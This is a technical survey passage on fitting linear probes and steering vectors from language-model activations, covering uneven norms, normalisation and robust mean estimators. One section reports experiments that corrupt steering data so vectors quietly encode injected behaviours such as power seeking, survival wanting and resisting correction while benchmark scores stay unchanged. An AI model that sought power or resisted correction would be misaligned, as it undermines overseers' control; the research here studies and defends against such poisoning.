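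A very heavy penalty, which reduces the fit to the average of $y_i x_i$, gives a case that is easy to work out by hand. If the labels contain no noise,

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{2}{\pi}\,\delta.$$

With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the predicted cosine is 0.37 between the fitted and true directions, and 0.13 between two separate fits. These figures are probably too low for real activations, which usually vary mainly in far fewer directions.

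The Gaussian model has almost equal norms, so it bears on high-norm examples only by analogy, but the heavy-penalty case is simple to extend. Multiply each activation by a random factor $c_i$ that is unrelated to its direction. The alignment grows with the average of $c_i$ and the noise with its root mean square, so the effective number of examples becomes

$$n \cdot \frac{(\text{mean of } c_i)^2}{\text{mean of } c_i^2}.$$

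If 1% of activations are ten times as long as the rest, the effective sample size is about $0.6\,n$, equivalent to losing 40% of the data. Row normalisation restores it to $n$. Long activations that share a direction do more damage, because their contributions add up instead of partly cancelling.

In Gao and colleagues' model, test accuracy depends on the fit only through $\alpha/\sigma$, which also determines both cosines. The penalty with the best accuracy therefore also gives the best direction and the best agreement between separate fits. This would justify choosing the penalty by validation accuracy. To compare the theory with real activations, Gao and colleagues varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. Predicted and measured accuracy had a median correlation of 0.90, but they chose the most favourable penalty for each combination. The comparison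 tested the accuracy trend but not the predicted cosines. On real activations, however, they found that the difference in means was more stable on average than their tuned probe but less accurate.

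## Measurements on real activations: how uneven norms are and what equalising them costs

The worked examples so far contain one activation with a norm more than a hundred times that of the others. Real activations come close to this ratio at some token positions but are far below it at others, so whether a probe needs protection against large-norm activations depends largely on which tokens it uses.

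### How much norms vary

Aparin and Gaintseva measured norms in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran ten collections of text through each model, including news, code, scientific papers and online comments, and took the activations three quarters of the way through the network. They report the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. The table gives averages over the ten collections.

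| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 100% | 21.1% |

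The Llama and Qwen figures imply that few activations at the last prompt token have norms far above average. By Chebyshev's inequality, a CV of 8% means that at most 0.64% of activations can have at least twice the average norm, and at most 0.008% can have at least ten times the average. For Gemma, the same bounds are 28% and 0.34%. Gemma's CV ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers, while no other model exceeded 15% on any collection. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the cause is where Gemma places its normalisation steps.

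You need a histogram, not just a CV, to tell whether a few activations are very long or many are moderately long. The CV is 82% if 1% of activations are ten times as long as the rest, and 50% if half are three times as long as the other half. The first pattern is more dangerous for a difference in means.

Pooling all the prompt tokens raises the CV to at least 100% in every model. In Llama and Qwen, the main reason is the first token, which often has a massive activation. One token in 100 with a norm about 94 times that of the others would produce a CV of 479%, the figure for Qwen2.5-7B. The norms vary little after the first few positions. They also vary little across generated tokens in most of the models, though not in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

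These figures indicate how much a difference in means could gain from equal norms. In terms of the CV, the earlier formula for the effective number of examples becomes

$$\frac{n}{1 + \text{CV}^2}.$$

This is about $0.99\,n$ for the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and $0.78\,n$ for the last prompt token in Gemma. It is about $0.04\,n$ for all prompt tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen figure is probably too high, because first tokens tend to point the same way.

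### Probes on raw activations, normalised activations and norms alone

For each model and dataset, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes. The first used raw activations, the second used row-normalised activations, and the third used only the norm, a single number. The four datasets cover truthful and false answers (TruthfulQA), toxic comments (CivilComments) and the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB). These are the average accuracies over the four datasets:

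| Model | Raw | Row-normalised | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |

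Row normalisation reduced accuracy very little on these concepts. It lowered accuracy in 13 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, raised it in 10 and left it unchanged in 5. The average change was a loss of 0.04 percentage points, and the largest loss was 0.9 points.

Gemma's results are the most useful evidence because its norms vary most. Normalisation lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on CivilComments, where Gemma's norms had a CV of 82%, and raised it by 0.8 points on TruthfulQA, where the CV was 51%. Within each of the other six models, the norms were already nearly equal, so normalisation hardly changed the data, and the small differences in accuracy are weak evidence about high-norm examples.

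The norm-only probe is also a poor way to detect a few long activations. In the earlier worked example, it would get the one long example right and guess on the other 199, for an accuracy of about 50.5%. Norm-only accuracies near 50% therefore show that the norm doesn't separate the classes as a whole, but one class could still contain a few long activations.

Aparin and Gaintseva compared the accuracies of the raw and normalised probes but not their directions. In the worked example, a tilt of 37 degrees hardly lowered AUROC, so two probes with similar accuracy may have quite different directions. The paper's steering directions come from activations at the last prompt token. If the probes also use only that token, the comparison omits the positions where norms vary most.

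Norms had a much larger effect on steering. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept direction, then multiplied them by a factor. Increasing the factor from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 152 to 84 times its unsteered value, while the measured effect on the concept rose by only 1.4 percentage points. So a researcher who discards norms when fitting a direction may still need them when steering with it.

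### Probes that did worse than a uniform guess

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) compares two Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters each. One has a learned gate that multiplies each attention output by factors between 0 and 1, which greatly reduces massive activations. In the model without the gate, the largest activation norm in a 512-token passage averaged 11,855 across layers, and the largest single coordinate averaged 11,840, so nearly the whole norm was in one coordinate. In the gated model, the averages were 146 and 87.

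For each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the next token in passages of up to 128 tokens. Every token was a training example, so in the ungated model the first token of each passage supplied a high-norm example. After one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.001, the ungated model's probes in layers 8 to 28 did much worse than the gated model's, and even worse than assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

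The activations contained the information, but the original probes had not been trained well enough to use it. The optimum itself is unlikely to be the problem. A probe with zero weights already makes the uniform guess, so the weights that minimise the training loss must do at least as well on the training data. When Kim and colleagues standardised each coordinate, which leaves the set of possible linear classifiers unchanged, most of the gap disappeared with the same amount of training. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, where the first token has its massive activation, and it vanished when they left out the first position. Training for five passes with a learning rate of 0.0001 also largely closed this gap, with or without the first position.

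Very large entries make training difficult because the curvature of the loss along a coordinate grows with the coordinate's mean square. If one token in 128 has an entry of 11,840 in some coordinate, that coordinate's mean square is about 1.1 million. A step small enough to be stable there is about a million times too small for coordinates with a mean square near 1. Optimisers that adapt the step for each coordinate reduce the problem, but changing the large coordinate's weight by 0.001 still changes such a token's score by about 12.

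This is direct evidence that high-norm examples can slow down a fit. It applies to concept directions only by analogy, because Kim and colleagues measured prediction loss on a task with very many classes. Still, early stopping preserves the influence of high-norm examples, so a probe that stops too early could have a distorted direction as well as a poor loss. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, most earlier probing studies used raw activations. If one of those studies found that a layer lacked some information, it would be worth checking whether the probe had converged.

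### When a few coordinates dominate

Standardisation can greatly improve the difference in means, even though that method involves no optimiser. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) computes a direction of this kind from the contrast between a question's correct option and its wrong ones, and uses it to find answers that a model knows but conceals. On Gemma-3, which has massive activations, standardising the coordinates raised the rate of correct recognition from 0.389 to 0.735. A logistic probe on the standardised activations gave similar results.

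*Don't Ask* (2026), a study of models' numeric reports about themselves, instead divides the difference in means by the variance within each class, coordinate by coordinate:

$$w_j = \frac{\mu_{+,j} - \mu_{-,j}}{\tfrac12\left(s_{+,j}^2 + s_{-,j}^2\right)}.$$

This is the same as standardising first, except that it uses the variance within the classes instead of the overall variance. The difference in means on standardised activations is $(\mu_{+,j} - \mu_{-,j})/s_j$, and converting it into weights on raw activations divides by $s_j$ again. The method is also linear discriminant analysis with the correlations between coordinates set to zero, which makes it usable with very few examples.

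The study had only 20 to 24 questions for each direction. With 22 examples per class, an uninformative coordinate with a standard deviation of 1,000 will typically differ between the class means by about 300 by chance. If an informative coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference of 1, the uninformative one gets 300 times as much weight in the raw difference in means. Dividing by the variance reduces its weight to 0.0003 times that of the informative one. In a model with activation variance concentrated in one coordinate, leaving out the division made the separation between the classes collapse or change sign over whole ranges of layers.

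Both results mainly concern columns with extreme values and don't isolate the effect of a few long rows. Row normalisation would not fix such columns, because it scales every coordinate of an activation equally and a dominant coordinate stays dominant. This might explain why Gemma-2's accuracy in Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison was so low with and without normalisation. This is a guess, because they did not include a standardised probe.

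Large coordinates also distort comparisons between directions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a safety direction in a base model with its counterpart in a derived model. On raw activations, the cosine between the two ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across different splits of the data for the same model. The paper attributes this instability to the few largest coordinates and does not interpret the values. For its main results, it divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. A reported directional stability of 0.9 therefore means little unless the study states whether it used raw or rescaled coordinates.

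### Evidence that norms carry information

The strongest evidence on both sides comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. A common method estimates the mean of each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, then flags an image if its Mahalanobis distance from every class mean is large. Linear discriminant analysis also assumes a shared covariance, so unequal norms could affect both methods similarly.

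*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that activation norms in some classifiers varied both between and within classes, by much more than a Gaussian model would predict. In one such classifier, a detector of unfamiliar images accepted images with small norms as familiar almost regardless of what they showed. The paper normalised all the activations before estimating the detector's means and covariance. Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, this reduced the average false-positive rate (the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones) from 42.5% to 34.9%.

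Normalisation made three of the 44 classifiers worse. Two of them had been trained with a recipe that already gave fairly even norms, and their false-positive rates rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. This suggests that normalisation can make a classifier slightly worse when the norms vary little to begin with.

Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried intermediate amounts of normalisation:

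$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{\|x\|^{\alpha}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged, and $\alpha = 1$ scales it to unit length. The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet-200 (200 classes). The maximum-probability score is the classifier's highest class probability, and the energy score is the log of the sum of the exponentiated class scores. The curvature score is the paper's own method.

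| Dataset and detection score | None | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum probability | 89.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, curvature | 89.7% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| ImageNet-200, maximum probability | 87.4% | 88.3% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-200, energy | 87.5% | 87.4% | 64.9% |
| ImageNet-200, curvature | 87.8% | 88.7% | 62.2% |

Full normalisation worked about as well as partial normalisation on CIFAR-10 but severely degraded most scores on ImageNet-200. For the curvature score, the best exponent was near 1 on CIFAR and about 0.2 on ImageNet. Park and colleagues conclude that full normalisation discards useful information in the norm.

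Full normalisation equalises the norms, but it also shrinks every activation while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Suppose an image has a score of 10 for one class and 0 for each of the other 199, and its activation has a norm of 20. The classifier gives the leading class a probability of 0.99. After division by the norm, the leading score is 0.5, if the classifier has no offset, and the probability falls to 0.008, close to the 0.005 of a uniform guess. Rescaling every activation to the average norm, instead of to 1, would equalise the norms without this overall shrinkage and would show how much the relative norms contribute.

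A linear probe trained on normalised activations is closer to Müller and Hein's procedure, which re-estimates everything after normalising. The harm that Park and colleagues found may therefore not carry over to probes. Both studies are about detecting whether an image is familiar, so they apply to concept directions only by analogy. An activation's size can reflect a network's confidence, so norms might also matter for concepts such as uncertainty, which Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison did not cover. Raw and normalised probes take little time to train, so it makes sense to compare their accuracy for each new concept.

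### Scaling in published recipes

Researchers scale activations in several ways, which have different effects on long rows and large columns.

| Operation | Effect on the relative norms of examples | Effect on large coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by one constant per layer | none | none |
| Standardisation | reduces a large norm if it comes from a few coordinates | puts all coordinates on the same scale |
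| Row normalisation | makes all norms equal | leaves them dominant within each activation |
| Leaving out the first token | removes the most extreme norms in many models | leaves outlier dimensions in the other tokens |

Standardisation is common in recent work that uses a ridge penalty. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) fits a penalised logistic regression after standardising with the means and standard deviations of the training portion. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does the same and explains that otherwise coordinates with high variance would dominate. On raw activations, such a coordinate can strongly affect the score with only a small weight, so a uniform penalty barely restrains it. A ridge penalty on standardised activations is equivalent to

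$$\lambda \sum_j s_j^2 w_j^2$$

on the raw weights, and therefore restrains high-variance coordinates more. The paper also saves the training means and standard deviations and uses them again when it tests the probe on other datasets or turns its weights into a steering direction. If a new dataset supplied its own standard deviations, the same weights would define a different direction on raw activations.

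*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which uses linear probes to detect falsehoods in language models, divides all the activations at a layer by a single constant, their root-mean-square norm over 512 training examples. This changes neither the direction of the difference in means nor the relative norms of the examples, but it does change the effect of other settings, such as a ridge penalty on the probe's weights. After division by $\kappa$, the probe needs weights $\kappa$ times as large to give the same scores, so the same penalty is $\kappa^2$ times as heavy as it is on raw activations. If the typical norm is 100, the penalty becomes 10,000 times as heavy, which brings a logistic probe closer to the difference in means.

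Hollinsworth and colleagues used no ridge penalty, but needing large weights also slows training. With a constant learning rate and one pass through the data, the validation loss of their linear probes fell from 0.620 to 0.499, 0.442 and 0.339 as the rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.005, the highest value they tried. They note that a wider search would probably reach a lower loss. The final probes trained for up to six passes, so they may have come closer to convergence. Their optimiser, a variant of Adam, follows a different path from plain gradient descent, so it is hard to predict how slow training affects the probe's direction.

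Dividing activations by a single constant for each layer and training stage does help when comparing across them. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) measures how much random noise a probe tolerates before it fails. During part of the training of a 1-billion-parameter model, the tolerated noise was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0, when divided by the typical size of the activations at each layer and stage. In raw units it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, which on its own would look like a loss of robustness.

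Row normalisation can also help after the direction is fixed. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) detects harmful requests from how an activation's projection onto a concept direction changes from layer to layer. The directions always had unit length. Normalising the activations as well raised the F1 score from 85.1 to 86.3 on Llama-8B, from 84.8 to 86.3 on Mistral-7B and from 88.0 to 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. Without this step, the projections also reflect differences in norm between layers and between prompts of different lengths. The experiment changes how the detector uses its directions, so it doesn't show whether normalisation improves the fit.

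Kim and colleagues left out the first position, which is the closest of these experiments to trimming by norm. This helped only when training was short, and they did not measure the change in direction. For some of their probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues clip the gradient of a batch of 32 examples rather than of each example. Their scaling makes a typical activation norm about 1 and their limit is also 1, so only an activation with a norm many times larger than usual would trigger the clipping.

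None of these recipes clips norms, but the measured CVs give a rough idea of how many activations clipping would change. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the CV is 8%, clipping at twice the average norm would change at most 0.64% of last-token activations. It could hardly reduce accuracy there, but it would also have few large norms to correct. In Gemma, the same threshold could change up to 28% of activations. The clearest test would be to fit the direction on all prompt tokens in a Llama or Qwen model, with and without clipping, and report the angle between the two directions and the accuracy of each.

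## Experiments that corrupt the training data on purpose

The correct direction in real activations is unknown, so researchers fit a direction on clean data, replace part of the data with bad examples, and measure how far the direction moves when refitted. Most of these experiments use difference in means. Making that method robust requires only a robust estimate of each class mean, not a new loss function.

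### Robust estimates of a mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values in each coordinate, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest, so it may drop an example in one coordinate and keep it in another. Both suit massive activations, which are extreme in only one or two coordinates. When outliers are extreme in many coordinates, the errors add up. If 10% of a class lies far out on one side of a Gaussian coordinate, the median of that coordinate moves by 0.14 standard deviations. If this happens in all 4,096 coordinates, the estimate is off by about 9 standard deviations.

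The geometric median is the point $y$ with the smallest total distance to the examples, $\sum_i \|x_i - y\|$. At that point the unit vectors towards the examples sum to zero (unless $y$ coincides with an example), so each example pulls equally hard however far away it is. Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it by repeating a weighted average:

$$y \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i x_i / \|x_i - y\|}{\sum_i 1 / \|x_i - y\|}.$$

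*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) gives a bound on the damage. If $B$ of $n$ examples are bad and $B < n/2$, the geometric median lies within

$$2\left(1 + \frac{B}{n - 2B}\right)$$

times the good examples' average distance from their own mean. For 10 bad examples in 100, the factor is 2.25. The norms of the bad examples do not appear in the bound.

Median of means splits the examples into $k$ blocks, averages each block and takes a median of the $k$ averages. In the 99-plus-one case, with ten blocks of ten, the long example at (0, 300) falls in one block, whose average is about (1.8, 30). The other nine averages lie near (2, 0), so the coordinate-wise median of the ten is about (2, 0.04). The tilt of the difference in means falls from 37 degrees to 0.6, and the random division into blocks adds an error of about 1 degree.

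Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, study the version that takes the geometric median of the block averages. Larger blocks have more symmetric averages, which reduces the gap between median and mean, while more blocks make the vote among them more reliable. For several classes of heavy-tailed distributions with covariance $\Sigma$, they prove an error of at most

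$$C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{k\,\|\Sigma\|}{n}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\sqrt{k}}$, where $\|\Sigma\|$ is the largest variance in any direction. Apart from the constant $C$, the first term is the ordinary sampling error of a mean. The theorem covers activations whose norms are naturally very uneven, but not examples that an adversary has planted.

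The estimator that did best in the steering experiments below comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It has three steps:

1. Compute a rough centre $c$ by coordinate-wise median of means on a share $\gamma$ of the examples.
2. Mark the $m$ examples farthest from $c$.
3. Return $c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - c)$, where the sum leaves out the marked examples and those used in step 1.

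An omitted example therefore counts as if it lay at the centre. Lee and Valiant prove that the error is close to the best possible for any distribution with finite covariance, if the variance is spread over enough directions. Their guarantee also assumes independent, uncorrupted samples, and its constants are so large that it requires about 28 billion examples even with $\gamma = 0.5$, the largest value allowed, and a 1% chance of failure. The practical version in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) uses half the data to estimate the rough centre and sets $m$ to the expected number of outliers. A simplified variant averages the remaining examples directly and leaves $c$ out of the result, which is close to trimming each class by distance from a robust centre.

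The table shows the results of applying the estimators to class A of the worked example, with one or ten of its 100 examples at (0, 300). The angles exclude random sampling error.

| Estimate of the class A mean | Tilt with 1 long example | Tilt with 10 long examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 37° | 83° |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.2° | 2° |
| Geometric median | 0.2° | 2.5° |
| Median of means, ten random blocks | 0.6° | usually about 83° |
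| Simplified Lee-Valiant, dropping 10 | 0° | 0° |

Median of means fails in the last column because ten long examples, scattered at random, land in six or seven of the ten blocks on average. The Lee-Valiant estimator also starts from a median of means, but this rough centre only has to be closer to the ordinary examples than to the long ones. The long examples are then still the farthest from the centre, so step 2 removes them.

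### Outliers at an ordinary distance

Outliers are usually harder to find than two-dimensional examples suggest. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, Gaussian examples with a variance of 1 in each coordinate nearly all lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from their mean, so a tight cluster of bad examples at the same distance does not stand out by norm or by distance from the mean. If the cluster makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, it still moves the plain mean by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

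The geometric median doesn't help against such a cluster. If the outliers are very far away and all lie in the same direction, they move it by about

$$\frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 - 2\varepsilon}}.$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 10% outliers, the geometric median moves by about 7.2. If the outliers are ten times as far away as ordinary examples, the plain mean moves by 64, so the geometric median removes most of the damage. If they are only as far away as ordinary examples, the plain mean moves by 6.4, and the geometric median does slightly worse.

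Other methods use the covariance matrix to find clusters. Eigenvalue filtering finds the direction with the most variance and, if that variance is too large, removes the examples farthest out along it. Quantum entropy scoring rates each example by how far it extends along all the high-variance directions together.

Both methods can fail badly when there are few examples. With 500 examples in 500 dimensions, clean Gaussian data already have a variance of about 4 in their most variable direction, purely by chance. The standard threshold for 10% corruption is 1.69, so the filter keeps removing good examples until few are left. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to

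$$\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n} + t/\sqrt{n}\right)^2,$$

with $t = 10$, which gives about 6. On a simple corrupted dataset of this size, the plain mean had an error of 2.47. Eigenvalue filtering had an error of 13.49 with the old threshold and 1.07 with the new one, and quantum entropy scoring went from 20.81 to 1.04. The mean of the uncorrupted examples alone would have an error of about 1.05. Probes often have more dimensions than examples, so software with the old threshold could easily make a direction worse.

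### Which estimators held up

Anderson and Phillips compared about ten estimators on Gaussian data, usually with 10% of the examples corrupted, and averaged the results over five runs. When the corrupted examples formed a cluster at an ordinary distance, the corrected filters nearly matched the mean of the clean examples. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and the simplified Lee-Valiant estimator did much worse. At high corruption rates, they seemed to do worse than the plain mean.

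The test that most resembles the high-norm case placed 70% of the outliers in a cluster ten times as far away as ordinary examples and the rest in a second cluster twenty times as far away, with the directions of the two clusters 75 degrees apart. With 10% corruption in 500 dimensions, these outliers should move a plain mean by about 23, more than twenty times the sampling error without outliers. The simplified Lee-Valiant estimator nearly matched the mean of the clean examples and beat the trimmed mean. This is direct evidence that removing the farthest examples works well against examples with very large norms, though only in simulated data.

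For real data, Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for land and 400 that use it for an area of study. They took the word's final-layer activation in four small language models with 384 to 768 dimensions, then estimated the mean for the first meaning while up to 45% of the examples had the second. Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the mean of the clean examples in all four models if it stopped once it had removed twice the expected share of outliers. The simplified Lee-Valiant estimator did about as well in three models but did worse in the fourth when many examples were corrupted. Eigenvalue filtering failed in all four because it assumes a covariance that real activations don't have.

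The results also varied with the type of data. Quantum entropy scoring still beat the plain mean on image activations, where dog pictures contaminated a set of cat pictures, and on word vectors, where unpleasant words contaminated pleasant ones. The Lee-Valiant estimator no longer had a clear advantage on these data.

On clean Gaussian data, most robust estimators had about the same error as the plain mean, while the coordinate-wise median and median of means did slightly worse, especially in high dimensions. Trimming and the Lee-Valiant estimator became noticeably less accurate when the user set the expected corruption much higher than the actual level. On the clean "field" sentences, Anderson and Phillips measured how well each estimate predicted a held-out activation. No method clearly beat the plain mean. Eigenvalue filtering was significantly worse in every model, and the coordinate-wise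 median was worse in three of the four.

Uneven norms can also make a robust estimator better than the mean of the uncorrupted examples. In one simulation, the uncorrupted examples came from a multivariate t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is equivalent to multiplying each Gaussian vector by its own random factor. Both corrected filters consistently beat the mean of these examples, because that mean is inefficient when norms are heavy-tailed. The planted outliers were at an ordinary distance, so the extra gain came from the naturally long examples.

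### Corrupted steering vectors

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, applied these estimators to concept directions in three language models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct). They used six behaviours from Anthropic's test sets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction. Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs of responses, one with the behaviour and one without. They computed the difference in means from 800 pairs and tested on the other 200. They corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs and averaged the results over three runs.

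They measured steering by how much more the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour. They tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed, so a corrupted vector could do worse because it pointed the wrong way or because it was too short. To separate these two effects, let $v$ be the clean difference in means and $\varepsilon$ the share of corrupted pairs.

- Random text shifts both classes towards the same point, which gives $(1 - \varepsilon)\,v$.
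- Swapped labels give $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,v$.
- Pairs for another behaviour, with difference vector $u$, give $(1 - \varepsilon)\,v + \varepsilon u$.

The table shows this calculation for three pairs of behaviours from the study, assuming $u$ and $v$ are equally long. "Length" is the vector's component along $v$, as a fraction of the length of $v$.

| Corruption | Turn at 20% | Length at 20% | Turn at 40% | Length at 40% |
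|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 0° | 0.80 | 0° | 0.60 |
| Swapped labels | 0° | 0.60 | 0° | 0.20 |
| Behaviour with cosine −0.67 to the target | 13° | 0.67 | 42° | 0.33 |
| Behaviour with cosine −0.12 | 14° | 0.78 | 36° | 0.55 |
| Behaviour with cosine 0.80 | 7° | 0.96 | 15° | 0.92 |

The measurements followed the same pattern. Sentences of random characters barely changed the vector's angle but shortened it, with little effect on steering for most behaviours. Swapped labels also barely changed the angle but shortened the vector much more, and steering weakened considerably once more than about 20% of the data had swapped labels. Anderson and colleagues note that retuning the steering strength would undo nearly all of this damage. Scaling a concept direction to unit length removes the effect of the shortening, so neither kind of corruption does it much harm, although sampling noise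 matters more as the difference between the means shrinks.

Adding pairs for another behaviour rotated the steering direction. When the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions, steering towards the target weakened. The model also showed more of the injected behaviour, except in some tests on Mistral and OLMo. When the behaviours were similar, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and the extra data sometimes improved steering towards the target.

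Overall, steering tolerated corruption of any kind in about 10% to 20% of the training data. The damage was hard to notice because scores on a 100-question general knowledge test hardly changed, and the target behaviour could still look normal when the vector also encoded a second behaviour.

Replacing the two plain means with Lee-Valiant estimates often restored the clean result. On clean data, the estimates performed almost as well as the plain means. With up to 30% random text in the data, the resulting vector was indistinguishable from the clean one. With swapped labels, the estimates nearly matched the clean result when less than 40% of the data was corrupted, mainly by restoring the vector's length. They also worked well when the injected behaviour opposed the target.

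The Lee-Valiant estimator could make the direction worse when the two behaviours were similar. In one test, power-seeking examples were mixed into the wealth-seeking data, and the Lee-Valiant direction ended up closer to power seeking than the uncorrected one did. The estimator had treated the wealth-seeking examples as the outliers. A rule based on distance alone will do this whenever the injected examples lie closer to the rough estimate of the centre than many of the genuine ones.

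The other estimators (median of means, quantum entropy scoring and coordinate-wise pruning) mostly gave nearly the same steering as plain means of the corrupted data, and quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the activations are too far from Gaussian and have too many dimensions. There is also a simpler explanation for median of means. If 20% of 800 examples are bad and the examples are split at random into ten blocks, each block has about 16 bad ones, so all ten averages shift together. The method is better suited to data with a few extreme examples than to data with many moderate ones.

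Subtracting the two activations in each pair before taking a robust mean should cancel anything the two responses share, including a large component unrelated to the behaviour, but it usually removed less of the corruption than treating the classes separately. Training on 8,068 examples instead of 800 made the results less variable, but corruption still weakened steering, and the Lee-Valiant estimator still repaired only part of the damage.

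### What the steering results imply for long activations

Anderson and colleagues mostly chose the bad examples for their content or their labels, so their experiments apply to high-norm examples only by analogy. The experiments may underestimate how well the simpler estimators, the median of means and the geometric median, could do, since both work best when the outliers are few and very far away.

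Anderson and colleagues came closer by placing outliers directly in activation space, clustered along a random direction and making up 30% of the data. They moved the cluster outwards until the steering vector had turned by a chosen angle. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but results differed greatly between the three trials, and in some cases a moderate turn improved steering. They wanted to find out how much angular error steering can tolerate, so the test provides little evidence about which estimator to use.

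Outlying pairs that make up 30% of the data also don't need large norms to turn the fitted direction substantially. If their difference vector is at right angles to $v$, it has to be only 2.3 times as long as $v$ to turn the direction by 45 degrees. If they were 1% of the data, it would have to be 99 times as long. A few examples can do as much damage as many only if their norms are extremely large, as the first token's norm is in many models.

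Activations with naturally large norms can distort means. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) computed the mean activation of 19 models. Subtracting this mean helps to train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many separate features. In four of the models, tokens with large norms made the ordinary mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long, and in three they also changed its direction. The geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median all avoided the problem. Because no one had planted these outliers, this is the most direct evidence that a robust mean is sometimes worth using on real activations.

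An error in the overall mean does not always reach the difference in means. If long tokens share a vector $r$ and make up shares $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ of the two classes, they add roughly

$$(\varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B)\, r$$

to the difference, which is zero when the shares are equal. But if $r$ is 100 times as long as a typical activation, a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the shares adds a tenth of a typical norm. That could easily be enough to matter when the class means are close together. Comparing the two shares is a quick way to tell whether a robust mean is likely to change the direction.

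### Logistic probes and concept activation vectors

Steering experiments don't show how contamination affects a trained classifier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of this with linear probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks on last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B, flipping up to 50% of the training labels and leaving the test labels clean. They compared logistic regression with a ridge penalty to logistic regression on sparse autoencoder features. The features gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level.

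This experiment is more relevant than most label-flipping studies because of the model it used. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B had by far the most uneven last-token norms in Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements, so some of the flipped labels probably landed on long activations, where they can seriously damage a logistic fit. Kantamneni and colleagues did not separate the results by norm or measure the angle of the weights, but the same data would allow both.

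*Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) tested a version of logistic regression that gives each example its own adjustable shift in the score and penalises the shifts so that most stay at zero. In simulations with randomly flipped labels, it beat ordinary logistic regression by a margin that grew with the noise, and it did no worse when there were no label errors. Fitting a penalised shift has the same effect as capping the slope of the loss, so, like Huber's loss, it probably gives little protection against activations with very large norms.

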